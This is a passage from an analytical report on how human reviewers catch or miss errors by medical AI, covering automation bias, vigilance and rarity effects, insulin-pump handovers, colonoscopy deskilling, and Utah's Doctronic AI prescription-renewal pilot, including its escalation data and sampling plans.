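The main counter-evidence is a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. Its summary, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, reports automation bias in 36.1% of deliberately misleading cases without explanations and about 17% with them. Six radiologists is a small sample, but the task may also matter. A radiologist can directly check a highlighted spot on a mammogram, whereas a highlighted patch of lung on a chest X-ray often fits more than one diagnosis.

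All the physicians in both of Qazi's trials had training in AI. Automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, but neither trial had an untrained group to show whether training reduced it. An editorial on the Taib study, quoted by Hall, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because even experienced radiologists might overlook a drop in performance after a software update. These tests would not change automation bias, but they could leave clinicians with fewer wrong outputs to catch.

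### Evidence from clinical use

A few studies of routine care help show how often clinicians miss confident errors at work, which experiments with planted errors can't. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites one on electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

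*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final notes, though some clinicians may have had the same idea on their own. In another 118 consultations, the system fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that investigators linked to the system. Harmful advice can evidently get past clinicians fairly often without a measurable effect on patients as a group, though 14 days is too short to reveal a missed cancer.

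Safety reports probably miss some of the cases in which an AI device gives a wrong output. In the United States, manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected device-related injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and clinicians and patients may do so. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports about AI devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All of them concerned 36 devices, about 5% of those in the study. The other 95% had no reports, although some of them have probably given wrong outputs.

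For a missed cancer to appear in MAUDE, someone has to diagnose it later, go back to the old scan and find the AI's result. They must then decide that the device contributed to the miss, rather than the radiologist who signed the report or a tumour that was too small to see. Even then, they may not consider the miss reportable, because a false negative within the device's expected accuracy is not a malfunction in the usual sense.

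The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) explains that it is often unclear whether an event had anything to do with the AI. One blood-glucose monitor accounted for 275 reports, many of which attributed the problem to the user, including one who had used expired test strips. A confident AI error that a clinician fails to catch could easily be recorded as use error too.

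MAUDE also contains little about the errors that reviewers catch. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. A radiologist who overrules a wrong output has done an ordinary part of the job and has little reason to report it. The database doesn't record how many patients each device has assessed, either. For both reasons, nobody can use it to calculate how often a device is confidently wrong or what share of those errors clinicians stop.

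Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports include the software version, the AI's output and its uncertainty, how the user responded and, where possible, the number of patients exposed. These details would make the known cases more informative, but they wouldn't uncover errors that nobody noticed. To find those, a hospital has to store every output, including the reassuring ones, and compare it with the patient's later diagnoses, as the Norwegian researchers did with a million old mammograms.

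## Taking back control after long trouble-free running

In most of the experiments above, reviewers encountered an AI error every few cases. A good device may run for weeks without one and then need a person to take over at short notice. The partly self-driving car in Cobbaert's comparison might travel 100,000 km before it has an accident, long enough for its driver to stop watching closely. That figure is only an illustration, but investigators have studied crashes of this kind.

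### A crash on a clear road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports a clear line of sight to the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. The driver of a car ahead had swerved around the Honda.

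Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. An eye-tracking camera set off alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but in the last five seconds the driver looked at the road for about one second in total.

The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation, which it also called complacency. That fits Cobbaert's comparison, although this car had covered only a little over 11,000 miles (18,000 km). The investigators did not interview the driver themselves, and inferred the complacency mainly from the driver's gaze and knowledge of the system. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars. One crash can't show that a good record made this driver less careful.

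In medical-device terms, this was also closer to a confident error. It wasn't a handover, because the alerts concerned the driver's eyes and the car gave no sign that it was unsure about the road ahead.

An earlier crash more closely resembled a handover. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and left the response to the operator, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and was streaming a television show on a phone. NTSB investigators calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so the operator could have stopped in time only by noticing the pedestrian before the software recognised the emergency. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to do so.

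### Why people miss rare errors

In the classic 1948 experiment on sustained attention, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and to report an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

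Rarity also causes misses when people are fresh and unhurried. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

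Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of exams with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 exams in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in daily work.

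The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that a false alarm would not worry a real woman, so they may have been more willing to report something. They raised more false alarms there, 27% compared with 20%, though the difference could be due to chance. A low-prevalence test in a laboratory would require thousands of normal exams, so this compromise is probably about the best evidence we can get.

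The galaxy-sorting experiment by Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite, with people recognising smooth galaxies best when these were rare. But participants only had to name the type of a galaxy in full view, whereas someone searching for a tumour or a tool can miss it by stopping too early. Checking an AI's work can involve either kind of task, so the rare-target research applies best to reviewers who must search an image for something the AI missed.

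### What a better device does to its reviewer

If a reviewer signs off 100 AI outputs a day and 1% are wrong, the reviewer encounters one error a day on average. If only 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer encounters one every ten working days. Each remaining error is harder to catch with the more accurate device, because the reviewer has less reason to expect it. The NTSB's Tempe report cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

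Whether patients are worse off depends on how much the device improves and how far the reviewer's attention falls. In the table below, the 70% in the first row matches the share of cancers that the radiologists in Evans's study found at about 1% prevalence. The 30% is an invented figure that represents a steep loss of attention.

| Device's error rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that reach patients |
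|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |

Halving the error rate leaves patients slightly worse off if the reviewer's attention falls this steeply. A tenfold improvement helps them even if the reviewer catches nothing, because only one error per 1,000 outputs would get through. Overtrust is therefore a poor reason to prefer a worse device, though it does cast doubt on the value of the review, which stops seven errors per 1,000 outputs in the first row and 0.3 in the last.

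If half the outputs in a manufacturer's usability test are wrong, the test will probably overstate the share of errors that the same reviewers would catch in a hospital, where they might see one error a fortnight.

### Where the driving comparison fails

A radiologist with a still image has time to enlarge it, compare it with last year's scan, leave it for an hour or ask a colleague. None of this was possible in the seconds before the Tempe crash. The radiologist also starts a handed-over scan from the beginning, whereas a driver who takes over has to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving while already responsible for the car.

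More time helps someone who already suspects that something is wrong, but it doesn't remove the problem of rare errors. The volunteers who searched for tools could look for as long as they wanted, and Evans's radiologists could do the same within the limits of a working day.

Overtrust can last longer in a radiologist than in a driver. A driver who looks away for too long may drift towards another car, and the fright is a reason to pay more attention next time. A radiologist who approves a false "normal" may learn of it two years later, or never.

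### Insulin pumps: the user is usually the patient

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, the operator is left with the rest, including situations the designers could not foresee or solve. The operator must also take over when something has gone wrong. The task is then harder than usual, and the operator has had little recent practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

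Automated insulin delivery is a good medical test of this argument. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too little insulin can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood within hours, while too much can cause low blood sugar and unconsciousness. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. The person who takes over is usually the patient or a parent rather than a clinician, and may be asleep, at school or driving.

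The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016 as the first system of this kind, left automatic mode according to fixed rules rather than a low confidence score. It could exit because the sensor had lost its signal or needed calibration, because the pump had delivered insulin at its upper or lower limit for hours, or because glucose had stayed very high. If sensor data were missing, the pump could first run at a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, which gave the user time to respond. It then returned to the rates programmed for manual use. The user had to prick a finger to measure glucose, enter the result, check the sensor and tubing, and decide whether to take extra insulin.

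Many users got tired of this. Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020). The share of time they spent in automatic mode fell from about 65% in the first month to about 51% in the sixth, and roughly 30% of them stopped using the system. This is nearly the reverse of Cobbaert's worry, because the system prompted users for help so often that they gave up on it.

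Newer systems interrupt less. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed 780G System* (2022) analyzed data from 4,120 users of a successor to the 670G and found that they spent about 94% of the time in automatic mode. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the 670G, because employees of the manufacturer, Medtronic, took part in the analysis and it covered people who had uploaded their data. The improvement is still large and probably makes daily life much easier. But time in automatic mode doesn't measure how well users cope when it ends, and users who have to take over only occasionally get less practice.

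Future systems may give wearers even less practice. Users of conventional automated pumps have to enter their meals and exercise. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes AI systems that would learn the wearer's habits and combine glucose readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and sensors that recognise hand gestures. A wearer who no longer has to estimate the carbohydrate in a meal may struggle to do so when the system fails.

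The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical insulin pump for intensive care that can hand over to a nurse. It divides the handover into four design questions: when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on and how. When the pump predicts that it will soon lose control of a patient's blood sugar, it sounds an alarm, puts an alert on the patient's record and requests a nurse. The nurse can see the reason for the handover, the insulin given so far and the pump's forecast. An early warning is far more useful than an alarm at the moment of failure, because it gives the nurse some of the time that the operator in Tempe lacked.

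The same pump can also be wrong without registering any uncertainty. In another of York's examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has treated septic patients successfully before but fails to detect the need this time, so it raises no alarm. York expects a trained clinician to spot the problem from the pump's explanation of its decisions. That seems optimistic, because explanations did little to help clinicians in the experiments with biased predictions.

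Insulin pumps used at home can also fail silently. If the thin tube under the skin kinks, the pump may for a while record insulin as delivered when it never reached the body. The wearer has to notice the rising glucose and suspect the tube, even though automatic mode appears to be working.

### Does skill fade?

If Bainbridge is right, people get worse at a task once a machine shares it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

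*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had more than 27 years' experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true drop could be small or large.

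The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI. The tool seems to add about three percentage points compared with days without it. Detection was still about three points lower than in the months before the tool was introduced, though that difference could be chance. If the decline is real, trials that compare AI with unaided examinations by doctors who also use AI may exaggerate its benefit.

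The study's design does not rule out other explanations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, or how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

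Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma harms the patient equally in either case, but a habit should be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, that last figure was no different from the rate before AI.

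The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But at a hospital that keeps its AI, doctors would have to manage without it during an outage, before any loss had time to fade. The trial also can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Since AI hadn't improved their detection, they may never have relied on it much.

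Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study's researchers replied to critics that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

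### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Hospitals could plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. Evans and colleagues did this with known cancers and suggest the method as a routine audit. It would measure how many errors reviewers catch under normal conditions, which few hospitals know. Planting cases is less certain to make reviewers more attentive. Radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers, even though these roughly tripled the prevalence of cancer.

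The extra work rises quickly if the aim is to make errors feel common. For a reviewer of 100 outputs a day from a device with a 0.1% error rate, one planted error a day brings the rate to about 1%. Bringing it to 10% takes about 11 planted errors a day, which adds about 11% more reviewing. A short burst of cases with many positives before the real work begins would take less effort. This has reduced the effect of rarity in laboratories, but Evans and colleagues had no evidence from clinics.

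Rotating reviewers addresses their fatigue but not the rarity of the problems they watch for. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two, and put a second operator in each car. Mackworth's participants performed worse after half an hour, so two hours may be too long for a monotonous task. Hospitals could more easily schedule short stints of review between other work.

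Uber also installed cameras that alert operators who look away from the road. In San Antonio, two such alerts did not prevent the Honda driver's death, partly because a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A camera would help radiologists even less, because they can look straight at a tumour and still dismiss it.

The obvious remedy for loss of skill is regular work without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, so that a decline in either is visible.

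The Polish results raise doubts about this proposal. After the AI arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Feedback might make the practice more useful. A doctor could examine a patient without AI, then run the software on the recording to see which polyps they had missed. For insulin pumps, simulation makes more sense than switching off automatic mode, because patients can practise handling a blocked tube or a lost sensor without putting their blood sugar at risk.

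## Prescription renewals in Utah: an AI that escalates doubtful cases

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. The system comes from Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. It approves routine renewals and escalates doubtful ones to a physician. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician also checks every renewal the AI approves, so there are data on the confident cases as well as the doubtful ones.

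Renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state hopes that faster renewals will reduce missed doses and avoidable hospital visits.

### How the AI handles a request

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI can renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

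A patient first proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with pharmacy records from Surescripts, a national source. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal.

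The AI must escalate if the request falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. It must also escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Finally, the AI must escalate when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't give the thresholds, explain how the AI measures complexity, or require a calibrated confidence score.

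A second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, has more concrete rules. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy as reasons for immediate escalation. An outside reviewer can check whether the AI escalated every patient it had been told was pregnant, but can't check whether an AI followed an unpublished threshold.

### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

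Doctronic's agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Press accounts differ on the details. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires review of every case. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase.

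Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

### Whether the AI is a medical device

States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to Utah. Some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

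LaRocco and colleagues read the FDA's January 2026 guidance as placing autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and note that the agency has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. Utah's waiver of its own rules doesn't settle whether the FDA regulates Doctronic's service. The state's agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs.

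The FDA has not intervened in the pilot, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to. This lets the pilot continue, but it isn't a finding that the AI is safe or falls outside device law. It also means the main evidence on safety comes from the pilot itself.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

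For every 1,000 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician found this justified | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample had 250 requests, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way for the 91% figure and about 11 for the share of justified escalations (69%).

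The 97% is also biased upward, because only the recommendations that the first physician questioned went to a second one, whose opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose that second physicians had reviewed every recommendation and had also questioned 9% of them. Both physicians would still have questioned the same 3%, so at least one would have questioned 15% (9 + 9 − 3). For the same AI, the state could then have reported that both physicians accepted 85% of the recommendations.

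### What the physicians' agreement can show

The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, and they review a recommendation the AI has already made. Nothing suggests the company pressed them to agree, but they are not neutral judges of their employer's product. Automation bias is probably the larger problem. In Dratsch's experiment, experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they had no stake in the software.

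The physicians questioned one recommendation in eleven, so they didn't approve everything. But that rate doesn't show how many bad renewals they approved. To measure that, the state would need to mix some unsafe test requests in with the real ones, or have physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

Doctronic also rates the risk of each disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reports that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". That is reassuring about the errors physicians caught, but a dangerous renewal that the physician also approved would count as an agreement, so it would never get a risk rating.

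The same page reports no serious safety incidents. Because a physician checked every renewal, there might have been none even if the AI was not ready to work alone. The office also wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

A harder problem is that the physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says Surescripts can leave out recent laboratory values, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active in pharmacy records. If the patient misunderstood the instructions and requests a renewal, the AI detects nothing unusual and approves it. A physician looking at the same information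 would probably agree.

This would be a confident error, and it would raise the agreement rate. More careful reviewers wouldn't prevent it, because the missing fact is in a record that neither they nor the AI has seen.

The memo's defence is that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests without looking closely at each patient, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber. This is fair, since the alternative to Doctronic is seldom a thorough consultation. But the memo concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

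The office decided not to recommend requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records, because that would exclude many patients without a regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for other risky drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of interacting painkillers and planned procedures, and it would escalate the case if any answer was yes. The memo also calls for current laboratory results on file for these drugs, although it states elsewhere that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

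### The pressure to loosen the threshold

Physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. But the state wrote in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't "rushing" to reduce it.

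There are good reasons to reduce it eventually, since an unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and a patient who has to wait may miss doses. But 31% doesn't show that the threshold is too strict. If wrongly renewing a drug is ten times as bad as escalating unnecessarily, the AI should escalate every case with more than about a 9% chance of needing a physician, and many of those escalations will be unnecessary. To tell whether the threshold is too strict, the company would have to look at the cases just above it, which a looser setting would stop escalating.

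Unnecessary escalations are also easier to notice than missed ones. A physician sees every unnecessary escalation, can label it as such, and may be annoyed by it. Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal, there may be no one who sees a missed escalation. A company that responds to the complaints it receives will therefore tend to make the AI escalate fewer cases, even if it doesn't intend to compromise safety.

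Suppose Doctronic changes the threshold so that the AI approves half of the 87 requests it escalated unnecessarily. Unless it can separate these perfectly from the 193 justified escalations, it will also approve some of those, say 10%. Physicians would then receive about 63 fewer cases per 1,000 requests, a reduction of more than a fifth, but 19 patients who needed a physician would get an automatic renewal. A physician would still see all 19 in the first phase, while the 10% sample in the third phase would include about two.

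The timing of a change therefore matters as much as its size, because results from the first phase apply only to the threshold in use at the time. A looser threshold needs a new test with full review. The agreement provides for regular updates to the AI's "safety parameters" but doesn't require Doctronic to repeat the first phase after an update. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of a similar risk in a commentary that TechTarget cites. She writes that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the original level of scrutiny.

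### What sampling would miss

Sampling works well for common problems. If the AI regularly failed to ask about allergies, a reviewer would notice within a few dozen cases. Sampling works less well for rare, serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient makes one request, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 patients include no such case, and a 29% chance that the first two phases together include none.

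In the third phase, if the AI issued 2,000 renewals a month, about two would be dangerous. A random 10% sample would miss both in roughly four months out of five. Over a year, physicians sampling 5–10% of renewals would see one or two of the 24 dangerous ones, and would still have to recognise the danger. By the time a physician reviewed the renewal, the patient might have been taking the drug for weeks.

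Pharmacists would still provide some protection, because they can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician, though they too may lack the patient's laboratory results. Doctronic could also sample more renewals of riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, and fewer of vitamins, which are on the list as well. Checking which patients were later admitted to hospital would help more, because it could reveal errors that both the AI and the physician missed.

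### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses and checks for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug has stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

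The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports monthly, and that the state can cancel the pilot. The state's main argument was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases, in which the AI would renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

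The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. The college first wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems and whether it works equally well for underserved patients.

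The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Its undated slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, report that it has removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. They also state that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because doctors often differ on borderline cases, but two doctors with the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong. As of early December 2026, the state appears to have published neither the independent evaluation nor newer figures on Doctronic.

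### New pilots

Utah expanded the programme before those results were available. In October 2026 it had three new pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). The slides for the board mention about 40 further proposals.

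Nolla's AI makes new treatment decisions, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do, but acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list. Nolla's pilot also has explicit conditions for moving to the next stage, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) lists as 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Two physicians independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the patient receives them.

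Doctronic's results show why such a condition needs a precise definition of agreement. The first physicians' 91% agreement would miss a 95% threshold, while the 97% figure would meet it. The absence of serious adverse events among 100 patients is also weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### What prescribers would accept

In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues of 136 clinicians who prescribe, 23.5% supported letting an AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions. Support was 14% for patients with complex conditions, and 5% or less for high-risk renewals or new prescriptions of any kind.

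The researchers then asked about an escalation mechanism based on calibrated confidence, and 67.4% of respondents would not permit AI prescribing without one. This figure doesn't show how many would permit it if the mechanism were in place, because the question offered no separate answer for people who oppose AI prescribing altogether. Some of those people probably chose this answer as the strictest available.

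5.3% thought that the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold. Most preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of member, though no single option had a majority. In Utah the state oversees the pilot, but the published agreement gives no numerical threshold, and Doctronic's co-founder describes tuning the system as something the company can do.

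When aleatoric doubt caused the escalation, 71.0% of respondents wanted the screen to show a summary of the options, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. They were more divided about epistemic doubt, with 46.9% wanting only the data and 36.9% wanting the options. A company that showed only the data in those cases would still go against the wishes of about half its users.

LaRocco and colleagues also described cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed, and asked respondents to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, respondents held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient. When the AI had prescribed without escalating, they rated the company's responsibility 0.29 points higher if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. They seem to regard a confident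 error as the worse design failure. They held clinicians somewhat more responsible when an unsure AI had escalated the case and the clinician had agreed with it.

Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for rural family doctors, whose patients the Utah pilot is partly meant to help. The researchers also suspect that people with strong objections were more likely to answer. Respondents judged imaginary cases with no time pressure, and a physician with a long queue of escalated renewals might be less willing to accept responsibility for them.

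## Devices that remove the human reviewer

In its later phases, the Utah pilot would let an AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. Some medical devices already decide high-confidence cases without a reviewer. This saves clinicians' time, and it is also safer if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

Suppose a device gives 1,000 confident outputs and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also overrules 1% of the 990 correct outputs, which adds about 10 new errors. Patients are left with 15 errors instead of 10. Review reduces the number of errors only if

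*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the device's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. In this example, the reviewer can wrongly overrule at most about one correct output in 200. If the device's error rate fell to 0.1%, the limit would be about one in 2,000, so a more accurate device is harder for a reviewer to improve on.

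This arithmetic weights all errors equally. But overruling a correct "normal" on a mammogram sends a healthy woman for unnecessary tests, while overruling a wrong one may find a cancer. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the reviewer in the example prevents harm equivalent to 100 false alarms and causes 10. The argument for removing the reviewer is strongest where both kinds of error do similar harm, or where the reviewer catches almost nothing.

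### Laboratory software that nobody may overrule

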